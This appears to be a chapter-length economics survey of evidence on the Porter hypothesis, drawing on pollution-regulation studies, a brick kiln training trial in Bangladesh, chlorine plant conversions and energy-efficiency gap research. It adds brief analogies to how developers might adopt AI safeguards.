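- The weak version holds that environmental regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation. It allows that the innovation may cost firms more than it earns them.
- The narrow version holds that certain types of regulation stimulate innovation, namely those that set outcomes and leave the method open.
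- The strong version holds that regulation can lead firms to innovations that both satisfy the rule and increase profits.

The weak version is compatible with ordinary economics. If X is the set of everything a firm could do, S is the smaller set that a rule permits, and π(x) is the profit from choice x, then

max π(x) over S ≤ max π(x) over X

A firm that was already making the best choice can't gain from having fewer choices. It may well do more research after the rule to comply more cheaply, but it would have earned at least as much without the rule. The strong version requires that the firm wasn't already making the best choice, or that the rule changes π itself, for example by binding its rivals too.

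### Do rules lead to more innovation?

Jaffe and Palmer looked at how research spending moved with compliance costs in 24 groups of American manufacturing industries between 1975 and 1991. They estimated

log(R&D) = β₁ log(value added) + β₂ (government R&D) + β₃ log(last year's compliance spending) + industry effect + year effect + error

The industry effect controls for permanent differences between industries, such as drug companies doing more research than sawmills. The coefficient β₃ was about 0.15, so when an industry's compliance spending rose by 10%, its research spending rose by about 1.5%. Without the industry effects, the coefficient was negative, because high-technology industries do a lot of research and spend relatively little on pollution control. The 0.15 is an average, and the relationship varied widely between industries. It was clearly positive in a third of them and clearly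 negative in fabricated metals.

They found no such relationship with patents. They also declined, for good reasons, to call their work a test of the Porter hypothesis. Compliance spending depends on how a firm responds as well as how strict the rule is, so a firm that complies inefficiently appears to face stricter regulation. And extra research could mean that regulation prompted firms to think more creatively, or it could be "an expensive diversion" from projects that would have earned more.

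Counting patents of every kind may have hidden an effect of regulation. Ambec and colleagues list several later studies that counted only environmental patents and found that stricter regulation was associated with more of them. Popp, for instance, found that patents on relevant equipment jumped soon after the United States, Germany and Japan tightened their limits on sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides.

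The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, requires large industrial sites to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit but exempts smaller ones. This allowed a cleaner comparison because some regulated firms closely resemble unregulated ones. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, matched such firms and estimated that the market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated firms by as much as 10%, with no fall in those firms' other patents. Critics of Porter had expected green research to displace other research. Regulated firms produce a small share of all low-carbon patents, however, so the estimated increase in Europe's total was only about 1%.

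Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation increased green innovation overall. Together with the patent studies, this leaves the weak version of the hypothesis fairly well supported. Few economists on either side would be surprised that firms look for ways to reduce pollution when they have to.

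### Does flexibility help?

There is less evidence for the narrow version, partly because governments rarely used flexible rules for a long time. Jaffe and Palmer could not test it because nearly all the American rules in their data prescribed methods as well as goals.

*Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2009) uses a 2003 postal survey of about 4,200 manufacturing sites in seven countries, each with more than 50 employees. Managers said how strict their environmental rules were, which types of rule mattered to them, and whether the site had a research budget for environmental matters. Sites were more likely to have such a budget if performance standards, which limit emissions without saying how to meet the limit, mattered to them. Technology standards, which specify equipment, had no clear effect, as the narrow version predicts. But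 environmental taxes also had no clear effect, even though they are among the most flexible instruments. Lanoie and colleagues suggest that the taxes were too rare and too low to matter.

Two of the cases that Ambec and colleagues review show how firms respond to flexible regulation. When the United States replaced its technology standard for sulphur dioxide with tradable permits, power companies switched to coal with less sulphur and found better ways of blending fuels. Responsibility also moved from engineers and chemists to financial executives, who treated permits as assets. Costs were well below projections, although the programme was still a net cost. In Sweden, a study of 114 combustion plants found that a charge on nitrogen oxide emissions brought extensive reductions, many at little or no cost.

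Zhang and colleagues also read their 58 papers as support for the narrow version. But they found that command-and-control regulation, in which the government prescribes what firms must do, drove green innovation most consistently and effectively. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that flexible rules work best. One possible explanation is that governments tend to enforce direct orders more strictly than they price pollution, in which case the comparison doesn't separate the effect of flexibility from that of strictness.

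### Do firms end up better off?

Most early studies of productivity went against the strong version. Gollop and Roberts, for example, estimated that limits on sulphur dioxide cut productivity growth in American power generation by 43% during the 1970s. Studies like this compare how much firms produce from a given quantity of labour, fuel and equipment. They don't count cleaner air as output, so even a scrubber that works perfectly appears only as a cost.

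The best-known exception comes from Los Angeles, where oil refineries faced some of the strictest air pollution rules in the country. *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (Berman and Bui, 1998) compares them with refineries elsewhere between 1979 and 1992. Each new local regulation cost a plant about $3 million when it took effect and another $5 million when its limits tightened. But productivity in the Los Angeles refineries rose sharply between 1987 and 1992, while it fell at refineries in other regions. The study shows that productivity can rise under expensive rules, but it can't rule out that something else about Los Angeles in those years helped its few refineries.

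*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012), a much larger study, found mostly the opposite. It used 1.2 million annual observations of American plants from 1972 to 1993. Under the Clean Air Act, counties that miss federal air quality standards have to regulate polluting plants more tightly, so the study could compare plants across both places and industries. Stricter regulation lowered the productivity of surviving polluters by about 2.6%, or 4.8% after correcting for price changes and for plants that had closed. However, rules on carbon monoxide seemed to raise productivity, especially at refineries. Berman and Bui may therefore have found a real effect in an unusual industry.

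The seven-country survey is one of the few sources that can trace how rules affect innovation and how both affect profit. Its coefficients are hard to interpret directly, so the figures here convert them into probabilities for a typical site. If a site under moderate rules had the sample's average 9% chance of having an environmental research budget, strict rules would raise that chance to about 14% and lax rules would lower it to about 6%. With innovation held constant, strict rules would also reduce a typical site's chance of reporting a profit from about 57% to 49%. According to Ambec and colleagues, the innovation that rules prompted improved business performance, but not by enough to offset this direct loss.

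The survey has several weaknesses. Only a quarter of the sites replied, and in France only 9% did. Managers judged both how strict their rules were and their site's performance, and managers of struggling factories may well find the same rule stricter than managers of thriving ones do. The survey also covered only one period, but innovation takes time.

In an earlier study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, Lanoie and other co-authors allowed for delays of up to four years in the effect of regulation on productivity. Tighter regulation reduced productivity in the first year, raised it slightly in the second, and brought larger gains in the third and fourth that more than made up for the initial loss. The gains were greater in industries with more outside competition.

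### Who gains and who loses

Averages can also conceal which firms benefit. OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises work by Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer on 17 rich countries from 1990 to 2009, with data on individual firms from 11 countries between 2000 and 2009. They let the effect of tighter policy vary with a firm's distance from the most productive firms in its industry. In one version of the estimate, the effect on productivity growth was proportional to

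0.34 − 0.18 × gap

so it was positive for the leaders and turned negative once the gap exceeded about 1.9. Only the most productive fifth of firms gained, while the least productive half lost. Market-based policies did less harm to productivity than other kinds, which gives the narrow version some further support.

The results looked better for whole industries. The most advanced industries became more productive in the short term, and none became less productive. The researchers found signs that the difference came from weak firms closing. Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size, with productivity of 100 and 60. A new rule lowers the first to 98 and drives the second out of business. Average productivity rises from 80 to 98, although neither firm has improved. That could fairly count as a gain for the industry, but it isn't an innovation offset, and it gives a firm no reason to welcome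 the rule in advance unless the firm expects to survive.

The broadest review of the evidence has the same problem. In *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, Cohen and Tubb (2018) collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The estimates were mixed in sign, and the most likely result was statistically insignificant. That doesn't prove there was no effect, because many studies are too small to detect a change of one or two per cent. Positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version, in which strict but flexible rules make a country more competitive over time, but it is equally consistent with production moving from weaker firms to stronger ones.

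A firm deciding whether to comply early can reasonably expect a modest cost and some chance of a gain, with a better chance if it is already among the best in its industry. The rules can still be worthwhile despite such costs. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* concludes that environmental regulation raises production costs and lowers productivity, but that its benefits to society appear to be much larger than the costs of compliance.

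### From pollution to software

These studies measure what happens to research, patents and productivity when governments impose rules. None measures whether safety measures that also improve performance spread faster than others. The Porter studies mostly treat compliance as a single cost, so they can't distinguish a firm that redesigned its process from one that bought a filter.

The evidence does support the more limited claim that regulation can create bundled measures as well as spread them. Firms under pressure to reduce a harm look for cheaper ways to do it, and a few of these turn out to save money. The effect is small if research spending rises by only 1.5% for each 10% increase in compliance costs, though the studies of environmental patents suggest that more of the extra effort goes into reducing the harm.

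The best-studied rule for digital technology is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how companies handle Europeans' personal data since May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the regulation led about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. Users may have been better off without some of the lost apps, but the study estimated that they also lost valuable products that developers would otherwise have created.

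Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, estimated that companies exposed to the GDPR lost about 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected, perhaps because they could spread the fixed cost of compliance over more customers. The strongest firms also coped best with environmental policy. Neither study looked for the kind of innovation that interested Porter, such as a way of protecting privacy that also made a product cheaper to run.

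Rules on AI safety are newer still, and nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of their effect on innovation or productivity. A useful study would have to separate research on cheaper safeguards from other AI research, because total spending on AI has risen steeply for reasons largely unrelated to regulation.

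## Pollution controls that also cut costs: brick kilns and chlorine plants

A firm can cut pollution by running its equipment differently or by replacing it. Either can save money, but replacement may mean scrapping equipment that still works. A randomised trial at brick kilns in Bangladesh tested operating changes that used the existing kilns, and a study of American chlorine plants followed a cleaner process that required new equipment. Unlike most tests of the Porter hypothesis, both studies tracked a particular technique from site to site.

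### Decades of rules and expensive kilns

Bangladesh has more than 7,000 brick kilns, most of which burn coal during the dry season from November to May. Brickmaking produces about 17% of the country's carbon dioxide and 11% of its particulate pollution, according to *Training brick manufacturers to reduce emissions in Bangladesh*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The pollution kills an estimated 6,000 adults a year.

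Bangladesh's government has had strict rules for kilns since 1989 but has enforced them loosely, according to J-PAL's *Improving Brick Manufacturing in Bangladesh to Promote Clean Air and Better Health*. Most kilns stand illegally close to schools, according to Boston University's *Researchers Develop Practical Solution to Reduce Emissions and Improve Air Quality*, and kilns that officials shut down can reopen within months. A 2019 law widened the legal definition of a brick to include concrete blocks and other unfired products. Mongabay's *Brickmaking keeps eating farmland as Bangladesh misses clean build goal* (2026) reports that the government mandated these alternatives without supporting them.

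Since 2009 the World Bank and others have put more than $150 million into pilot projects for modern kilns, with little uptake, according to Down To Earth's *Bangladesh's brick kilns find a shockingly simple path to going green*. *Reducing Emissions and Air Pollution from the Informal Sector* (Brooks, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) reports that modern kilns cost five to ten times as much to build and operate as traditional ones, and that few owners can get bank loans. Modern kilns make up fewer than 2% of registered kilns, and they have often cut emissions by less than their promoters claimed.

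Owners were more willing to switch to zigzag kilns, in which air winds between the stacked bricks and heats them more efficiently. Upgrading an older kiln costs about $42,000, according to IGC's *Health and environmental impacts brick kilns*, while one type of modern kiln costs at least $2 million. *Impact of South Asian brick kiln emission mitigation strategies on select pollutants* reports that, with government encouragement, the number of zigzag kilns rose from 150 in 2009 to 4,247 in 2017, while older kilns fell from 4,500 to 2,373. So official pressure may have had some effect where owners could afford to comply.

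But most owners ran their zigzag kilns incorrectly and missed much of the fuel saving. The owners in the trial had converted in 2014 on average, and eight years later many still stacked and fired their bricks inefficiently. The government's push to convert came first, and owners got much of the saving only after someone taught them to run the kilns correctly.

### Five changes to a kiln

*Reducing emissions and air pollution from informal brick kilns* (Brooks, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training would help. *Building Blocks of Change* (Brooks, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's earlier pilot. About 60% of kilns adopted the new practices, as did some kilns outside the study.

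The full trial covered six districts in the 2022–23 season. It began with 357 zigzag kilns, but 63 turned out to be ineligible because their owners burned only firewood or didn't operate that season, partly because coal was expensive. Of the rest, the government shut nine, six stopped early and three owners refused to take part. That left 276 kilns, with similar losses in each group.

The researchers randomly assigned the kilns to three groups. In the technical group, owners, supervisors and workers received training and then support throughout the season. Owners who had taken part in the pilot came to the training sessions so newcomers could ask them about the finances. The incentive group received the same help, and the researchers also urged its owners to reward workers for following the new practices, for example with bonuses or better meals. The control group received nothing until the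 following year.

The training covered five practices:

- One fireman feeds coal steadily for 30 minutes before a partner takes over. Previously two or three men fed it together for 10 to 15 minutes and then paused for 15 to 20. The coal piled up without enough air, so some of it never burned and the chimney gave off black smoke.
- Workers stack the bricks less densely, so that they fill 50–55% of the chamber instead of 60–65%, and leave two or three winding paths for air instead of one. The coal gets more air, the heat spreads more evenly and fewer bricks come out badly fired.
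- Workers spread at least nine inches of ash over the top of the kiln instead of six, which keeps heat in and cold air out.
- They close the kiln's entrances with a double wall 30 inches thick, with ash in the gap, instead of a single 10-inch wall.
- They burn sawdust in each newly lit chamber, which is too cool for coal to burn completely, and switch to coal once it is hotter than 700°C.

The researchers counted a kiln as an adopter if it used both the new feeding and stacking methods, which had saved the most fuel in the pilot.

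### Adoption and savings

| Group | Kilns | Adopters, 2022–23 | Adopters, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 89 | 66% | 73% |
| Incentive | 95 | 64% | 74% |
| Control | 92 | 20% | 57% (after training) |

Feeding and stacking accounted for nearly all of the change. Training raised the use of each by 42 to 45 percentage points, but raised the use of thicker ash and double walls by less than 10 points each. It did not raise the use of sawdust, which was scarce.

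A fifth of the control group adopted the practices without any training from the researchers. Their owners sent managers and workers to the trained kilns to learn, which is good evidence that they expected to profit. But because they learned from the trained kilns, the control group doesn't show how many kilns would have adopted the practices without the trial. That number would probably have been lower, which would mean the training raised adoption by more than the gap of about 45 points.

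Energy use fell by 10.5% on average across the two trained groups, including the kilns that ignored the advice. Since training raised adoption by 45.6 percentage points, the saving at a kiln that adopted because of the training was about 10.5% ÷ 0.456, or 23%. The last column below is calculated the same way.

| Outcome | Control average | Change across trained kilns | Change where training led to adoption |
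|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram of brick | 1.07 MJ | −10.5% | −23% |
| Carbon dioxide per season | 1,903 tons | −9% | −20% |
| Fine particles per season | 5.02 tons | −9% | −20% |
| Fuel cost per brick | 3.74 taka | −9.6% | −21% |
| Share of bricks in the top grade | 78% | +6.3 points | +14 points |

In the last column, the figures for fuel cost and brick quality come from the 2024 working paper, and the others come from the version in *Science*.

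The energy and quality figures are fairly solid, because engineers spent about 30 hours at each kiln weighing coal and grading bricks. The pollution figures are less direct, because Brooks and colleagues calculated them from each kiln's energy use during that visit and its output for the season, assuming that the kiln ran the same way all season. They also measured carbon monoxide in the flue gas, which shows how completely coal burns, but the readings were noisy and the average did not improve significantly. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the kilns burned less coal, but only weak evidence that they burned each ton more cleanly.

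Trained kilns spent about $17,900 less on fuel over the season than the control group's average of about $209,000. The trial found no sign that they used up some of the saving by producing more, as firms can when energy becomes cheaper. It also found no clear increase in the total value of the bricks, despite their better quality.

Research funds covered the cost of training and support, which was $486 per kiln. Each trained kiln emitted 171 tons less carbon dioxide. At an estimated $185 of climate damage per ton, that reduction is worth about $31,600, or 65 times the cost. The working paper gave a ratio of 190, based on a training cost of $166. The carbon saving is uncertain, but even at the low end of the working paper's range, 53 tons, the benefit would be about 20 times the $486 cost.

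The owners' fuel savings were about 37 times the cost of the training, so they could easily have paid for it themselves. The pilot suggests they hadn't because they didn't know how to run a zigzag kiln correctly or how much money doing so would save.

### Why a third of trained owners held out

Training removed most of that ignorance, yet about 35% of trained owners did not adopt both practices in the first season. Some were just slow to adopt, since adoption rose another nine percentage points the next year. Education and experience don't seem to explain the rest, because the training worked about equally well for owners whatever their level of either.

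In interviews, owners worried that their workers would be unwilling or unable to follow the new methods. They had some reason to worry, because the owner keeps the fuel saving while the workers have to change their routine, spread more ash and load bricks faster to keep up with a faster-moving fire. Workers may also earn less if they slow down while they learn.

A cautious owner could refuse even a large expected saving. A kiln that adopted the changes because of the training saved roughly $39,000 on fuel. Suppose an owner feared that badly trained workers would ruin a tenth of the season's bricks, worth about $60,000. He would need to be more than 60% confident of success for the changes to look worthwhile. The $60,000 loss is hypothetical, and kilns in the trial had no such loss on average, but an owner could not have known that beforehand.

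The advice on rewarding workers should have helped with this problem, but owners in the incentive group were no more likely than others to offer rewards. The trial therefore can't show whether rewards would have raised adoption. Some owners said the new tasks weren't different enough to justify higher pay. Firms in other industries also fail to make profitable changes, and not only because of their workers.

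### Did owners adopt because it paid?

The trial can't establish whether owners accepted the new practices because they were profitable, or rejected modern kilns for lack of profit. Every practice it offered was meant to save fuel, and no group received the same training and visits for a cleaner practice that left the owner worse off. Some owners might have adopted such a practice anyway, perhaps to please the researchers or keep the government away.

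Modern kilns aren't a good example of an unprofitable practice either. Context's *Bangladesh closing clay brick kilns to protect environment* reports that a hybrid Hoffman kiln, the $2 million type, halves energy use by recycling its own heat, so it is also a bundled safety measure. But halving a fuel bill of $209,000 would save about $105,000 a year, so the kiln would take about 19 years to pay for itself, even without interest. This estimate is rough because kilns differ in size and fuel.

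| Change | Capital needed | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| New operating practices | None | 65% of trained kilns in one season, 74% in two |
| Upgrade to a zigzag kiln | About $42,000 | 150 kilns to 4,247 in eight years |
| Hybrid Hoffman kiln | At least $2 million | All modern types together are under 2% of kilns |

All of these changes can save fuel, and the ones that need less capital have spread further. But the operating practices came with free training and the zigzag upgrade had government encouragement, so the capital required may not explain the whole difference.

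The trial includes one comparison between a change with a proven payoff and one without. For *Productivity Gains and Work Conditions in Coercive Labor Markets*, Miller, Biswas and colleagues (2024) interviewed six people at each kiln, most of them workers. At half the kilns, at least one of the six met the US State Department's definition of a trafficking victim, and more than 70% of kilns used child labour. The new practices made the kilns more productive, but neither trained group had significantly less trafficking or child labour, and wages did not rise.

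The researchers had told owners in the incentive group that pilot kilns that rewarded their workers used less coal and made better bricks. The owners adopted the practices that would cut their coal bills but did not improve pay or conditions, where the payoff was less certain. This fits the idea that private gain drives adoption, but the owners also got more support for the technical practices. They received hands-on help with those all season, but only a talk, a handout, a poster and two follow-up visits about treating workers better.

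At the government's invitation, the researchers have since provided training for more than 800 other kilns. J-PAL reports how many kilns received training, not how many adopted the practices, so it isn't clear whether the trial's success has continued at that scale.

### Chlorine plants that kept their old cells

For an American chlorine manufacturer, choosing the cleaner technology was more like buying a modern kiln. Nearly all chlorine comes from passing an electric current through salt water in one of three types of cell. Mercury cells can release mercury, a poison that persists and builds up in living things. Diaphragm cells contain asbestos. Membrane cells, the newest type, do the least environmental harm.

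| Share of US chlorine capacity | 1975 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 22% | 10% |
| Diaphragm | 73% | 67% |
| Membrane | Under 1% | 20% |

Only eight of the 51 existing plants that Snyder and colleagues followed from 1976 to 2001 converted to membrane cells, the first in 1983 and the last in 1999. Membrane cells would give plants a private gain if they used less electricity than the other two types of cell, but the study does not compare their electricity use. It is therefore better evidence on how firms replace equipment than on whether private gains speed adoption.

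Direct regulation of chlorine plants had no statistically significant effect on conversion. Mercury plants faced strict rules on air, water and waste, but were no more likely to convert than diaphragm plants. A requirement to publish releases of toxic chemicals made no clear difference either. But there were only eight conversions, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. Plants that had to publish their releases converted at an estimated rate about twice that of other plants, but the margin of error runs from a quarter of the other plants' rate to nearly twenty times it.

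The cost of stopping production seems to have mattered more. When the price of chlorine was 10% above average, a plant's annual chance of converting fell from about 1.3% to 1.0%, possibly because a shutdown would have cost it more in lost sales. Plants that shared a site with a paper mill or plastics factory were also much less likely to convert. These factories often use the plant's chlorine, which is dangerous to transport, so stopping chlorine production can disrupt the whole site.

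Membrane cells gained most of their share because older plants closed. Of the 55 plants in the study's analysis of closures, 21 shut down. Rules aimed at industries that bought chlorine appear to have contributed. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol set a timetable for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, many of which contain chlorine, and in 1998 the United States restricted chlorine compounds from paper mills. A typical plant had a 2.1% chance of closing each year. The Montreal Protocol raised this by about 15 percentage points for the plants it affected, and the paper rule by about 11, although these estimates were less certain under different statistical assumptions. The same restrictions on ozone-depleting chemicals that appear to have closed some chlorine plants also led Raytheon to find its cheaper way to clean circuit boards.

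Plant closures can make a technology appear to be spreading when no one is adopting it. If an industry has 20 membrane plants and 80 older ones, closing 20 of the older plants raises the membrane share from 20% to 25%. An AI safeguard's market share could rise in the same way if developers that didn't use it went out of business.

### Why sunk capital slows adoption

Money spent on equipment is sunk if the owner can't get it back by selling the equipment. Sunk money shouldn't affect the decision to replace the equipment, but it gives the old equipment an advantage, because the owner pays only to run it and would have to both buy and run a replacement.

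Suppose, with invented figures, that old cells cost $200 per ton of chlorine to run, while membrane cells cost $170 to run plus $50 to repay the investment. Switching would save the owner of a working plant $30 a ton in running costs, but its private net cost would be $20 a ton, so the owner keeps the old cells. A company building a new plant has to buy cells in any case. If old-style cells would cost it $200 a ton to run and $40 to buy, it chooses membrane cells because they cost $220 in total instead of $240, a private net cost of −$20 a ton.

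In the same example, regulation could also close plants without converting them. A pollution fee of $10 a ton raises the cost of running the old cells to $210, which is still less than $220, so the owner pays the fee and keeps the old cells. Only a fee above $20 makes conversion worthwhile. If rules on chlorine's customers instead lower its price to $190, the old plant loses money on every ton and new cells wouldn't pay for themselves, so the plant closes. An existing membrane plant, which costs $170 to run, stays open.

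The kiln practices avoided this problem because they worked in owners' existing kilns. Some AI safeguards, such as filters, can similarly be added to a finished model. If a safeguard requires retraining, adopting it is probably cheapest when the developer is about to train a new model anyway. A survey taken midway between two models could therefore find low adoption even if the safeguard is a good one.

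A ban can force a change that firms would otherwise delay because they have already invested in older equipment. After mercury poisoning at Minamata Bay was widely publicized in 1972, Japan banned the use of mercury cells to make chlorine. The United States only tightened its limits, and nearly thirty years later mercury cells still provided a tenth of its chlorine capacity. But banning the worst technology doesn't guarantee that firms will choose the best one. Three American plants that gave up mercury cells replaced them with diaphragm cells, which were not the best alternative.

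## Why measures that would pay for themselves go unused

A chlorine maker that kept its old cells may have made the right choice, because new ones could cost more than they saved. But firms and households also turn down small changes that look likely to repay their cost within a year or two. Energy economists call this the energy-efficiency gap, the difference between the energy-saving investments that would apparently save people money and the ones they make. The gap can't occur in the threshold model, which assumes that users take the gains on offer.

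Gerarden, Newell and Stavins (2015), in *Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap*, sort the possible explanations into market failures, behavioural anomalies, and errors in models and measurement. In a market failure, people may decide sensibly but face the wrong incentives or lack the means. A landlord has little reason to buy an efficient boiler if the tenant pays the gas bill, and a shopkeeper can't buy one if no bank will lend to her. Behavioural anomalies are mistakes by the person deciding, who might ignore a saving because it arrives a few dollars at a time. Errors in models and measurement are mistakes by the analyst, who may have overstated the savings or left out a cost, and so counted a measure as profitable when it wasn't.

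Market failures and managers' mistakes would support Porter's view that firms miss chances to profit, while analysts' errors would support his critics. The remedies also differ. A loan or a new contract can fix some market failures, and better information may correct a manager's mistake, but if the analysts were wrong and the savings don't exist, pressing people to adopt the measure costs them money. In *An Assessment of the Energy-Efficiency Gap*, Gerarden, Newell and colleagues (2015) found that most of the explanations are sound in economic theory but that the strength of the evidence for them varies widely.

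### How much a larger saving helps

The US Department of Energy pays for teams of engineering students and faculty to visit small and medium-sized factories and recommend ways to save energy. The teams estimate what each recommendation would cost and save, and usually phone six to nine months later to ask which ones the factory has adopted. *Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) analysed 38,920 of these recommendations, made to 9,034 factories between 1981 and 2000. The average project had an estimated cost of $7,400 and estimated savings of $5,600 a year, yet the factories adopted only 53% of the recommendations.

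Anderson and Newell estimated that plants would adopt about 70% of projects that repaid their cost almost at once and about 30% of those that took nine years. The estimates compare projects recommended to the same plant on the same visit, so differences between well-run and badly run plants can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that private gains raise adoption. But plants still turned down about three in ten of the projects with almost immediate payback, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule of adopting every project that pays back quickly enough.

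Cost also mattered more than savings. A 10% increase in a project's cost lowered its chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while a 10% increase in its annual saving raised the chance by about 0.6 points. In theory the two should matter equally, since the payback period is the cost divided by the annual saving. Managers may care more about money they spend now, or they may trust a supplier's quote more than a forecast of next year's gas bill. AI developers who reasoned the same way would respond more to a safeguard that was 10% cheaper to install than to one that saved 10% more computing time.

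The reasons plants gave for refusing don't show which explanation is right. By Anderson and Newell's count, up to 93% of the refusals could have had economic reasons, 82% institutional ones and 58% financial ones. The categories overlap because vague answers fit all of them, and the most common answer, at 27%, was that the plant was still considering the project. Some answers point to obstacles or risks that the auditors had left out, such as a lack of staff to do the work or possible problems with the product, so those refusals may have been sensible. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the adopted projects would have gone ahead without the visit.

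### Whether the saving is real

The US government's Weatherization Assistance Program pays to insulate poor families' homes, seal draughts and replace old furnaces. It covers a measure only if a computer model predicts that the energy savings will at least equal the cost. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested those predictions on about 30,000 Michigan households. They couldn't bar eligible families from the programme, so they urged a randomly chosen quarter or so of the households to apply. A canvassing company made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, helped people with the paperwork and sometimes drove them to the programme's office.

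All this raised participation from less than 1% to about 6% and cost more than $1,000 per additional home. Fowlie and her co-authors then compared the two groups' energy use and, as in the kiln trial, scaled up the difference to allow for the small share who took part. The work cut a home's energy use by about 20%, which is substantial but only about 30% of the saving the model had predicted.

| | Predicted | Measured |
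|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Money saved per year | $653 | about $233 |
| Annual return if the household had paid | about 12% | −2.3% |

The improvements cost an average of about $4,600 per home, roughly twice the value of the energy they saved over their lifetime. The return to society was even lower, at −7.8% a year after counting the reduction in pollution, because part of what a household saves on its bill is its contribution to the fixed cost of pipes and power lines, which other customers then have to cover.

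Families could have used up some of the saving by keeping their homes warmer, but surveyors measured indoor temperatures and found no significant difference. Fowlie and colleagues think the model is the most likely cause of the shortfall. It had overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%, which left more room to overestimate the savings. The industry also had little reason to find the error, because contracts didn't penalise anyone when savings fell short.

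They conclude that, at least for work on existing homes, "there may not be much of an efficiency gap to explain". This is convincing for families who would have to pay for the work themselves. It doesn't explain why so few of the families in the trial took part, since the programme offered them about $5,000 of free improvements. Applying was a burden. Families had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, the deeds to the home and social security cards for everyone who lived there, and they could then wait more than a year. The encouragement raised applications by 13 percentage points but completed work by only five, so many families applied but had not received the improvements by the end of the study.

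Fowlie and colleagues also cite a study of a Wisconsin programme that richer households could join, in which homes saved 29% as much gas as engineers had predicted. But Anderson and Newell found notes on actual savings for about 200 of the factory projects, and the savings exceeded the estimate more often than they fell short, although the notes are too patchy to prove much.

In Nairobi, an insulated charcoal stove cut users' spending on charcoal by 39%, according to *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies* (Berkouwer and Dean, 2022). The manufacturer had estimated 45%, which is within the study's margin of error. Berkouwer and Dean suggest that the estimate was accurate because the stoves are all alike and simple to use, and because people cook about as much as before. Houses vary far more than stoves do. By the same reasoning, the performance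 gain from an AI safeguard should be easier to predict if the safeguard works the same way in every system than if each developer has to adapt it.

### Who sees the saving and who receives it

A firm may not adopt a measure that saves money if the saving goes to the wrong person. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) studied football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Workers there cut hexagons and pentagons for the balls from sheets of artificial leather with metal dies. Hexagons fit together with little waste, but pentagons don't, and cutters typically wasted 20–24% of each sheet.

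The researchers designed a die that fits at least 272 pentagons on a standard sheet instead of about 250. It reduces a typical firm's total costs by only about 1%, but profit margins in the industry are about 8%, and the median firm could recover the full cost of switching in 43 days. In May 2012 the researchers began giving 35 firms the die and a half-hour demonstration. By August 2013 only five firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

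Ten of the 18 firms that explained why they weren't using the die said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed them down, at least while they were learning. If it doubled the time it took to cut pentagons, which is a cautious assumption, a cutter would need four hours to earn what he used to earn in three, while the owner would keep all the savings on leather. Making up the cutter's lost pay would have added only about 0.15% to the firm's costs, but owners rarely changed how they paid their workers.

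Cutters could also influence what the owner knew. One privately told the researchers that the die gave ten to twelve extra pentagons per sheet, then told his boss that it gave only two to four. Atkin and colleagues built a model to explain why an owner would listen to someone with such an obvious motive to mislead. The owner in the model doesn't know whether a new die is faster, slower but less wasteful, or just slower. A cutter paid by the piece recommends a faster die and advises against both slower kinds. His advice is useful because it identifies the faster dies, but it also leads the owner to reject slower ones that would save money. If the cutter's pay also depended on how much the die reduced costs, he would have a reason to recommend those too.

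In September 2013 the researchers tested this idea on the 31 firms that were still in business. At 15 firms, they explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the die. They reminded the other 16 firms of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 in the bonus group had adopted it, and none in the other group had.

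The bonuses came to $270 per firm, less than the $413 that the median firm could save each month. With so few firms, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The bonus also gave the owner a chance to watch his own cutter use the die, which may have convinced him that the saving was real. Atkin and colleagues argue that drawing the owner's attention to the die can't explain the result by itself, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the worker's extra pay from the effect of what the owner learned.

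One firm's behaviour does suggest that pay mattered. It bought 40 dies although it hadn't received a free one, and it paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus instead of piece rates. There was a similar conflict at the kilns in Bangladesh, where the owners kept the fuel savings while their workers had to change their routines.

### How soon the saving arrives

Firms also tend to want their money back quickly. Anderson and Newell looked at which projects each American plant accepted and refused, and worked out the longest payback period it seemed willing to tolerate. The median was 1.2 years. Suppose a machine costs $12,000 and saves $6,000 a year for ten years. It returns about 49% a year, but nearly four-fifths of the plants would reject it because it takes two years to pay for itself.

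In surveys, managers report using similar payback limits for investments of all kinds, so their impatience isn't specific to energy. It may partly be a defence against optimistic forecasts. A manager who expects savings to be half what an engineer promises can compensate by demanding a payback twice as fast, but this also rules out good projects with accurate forecasts.

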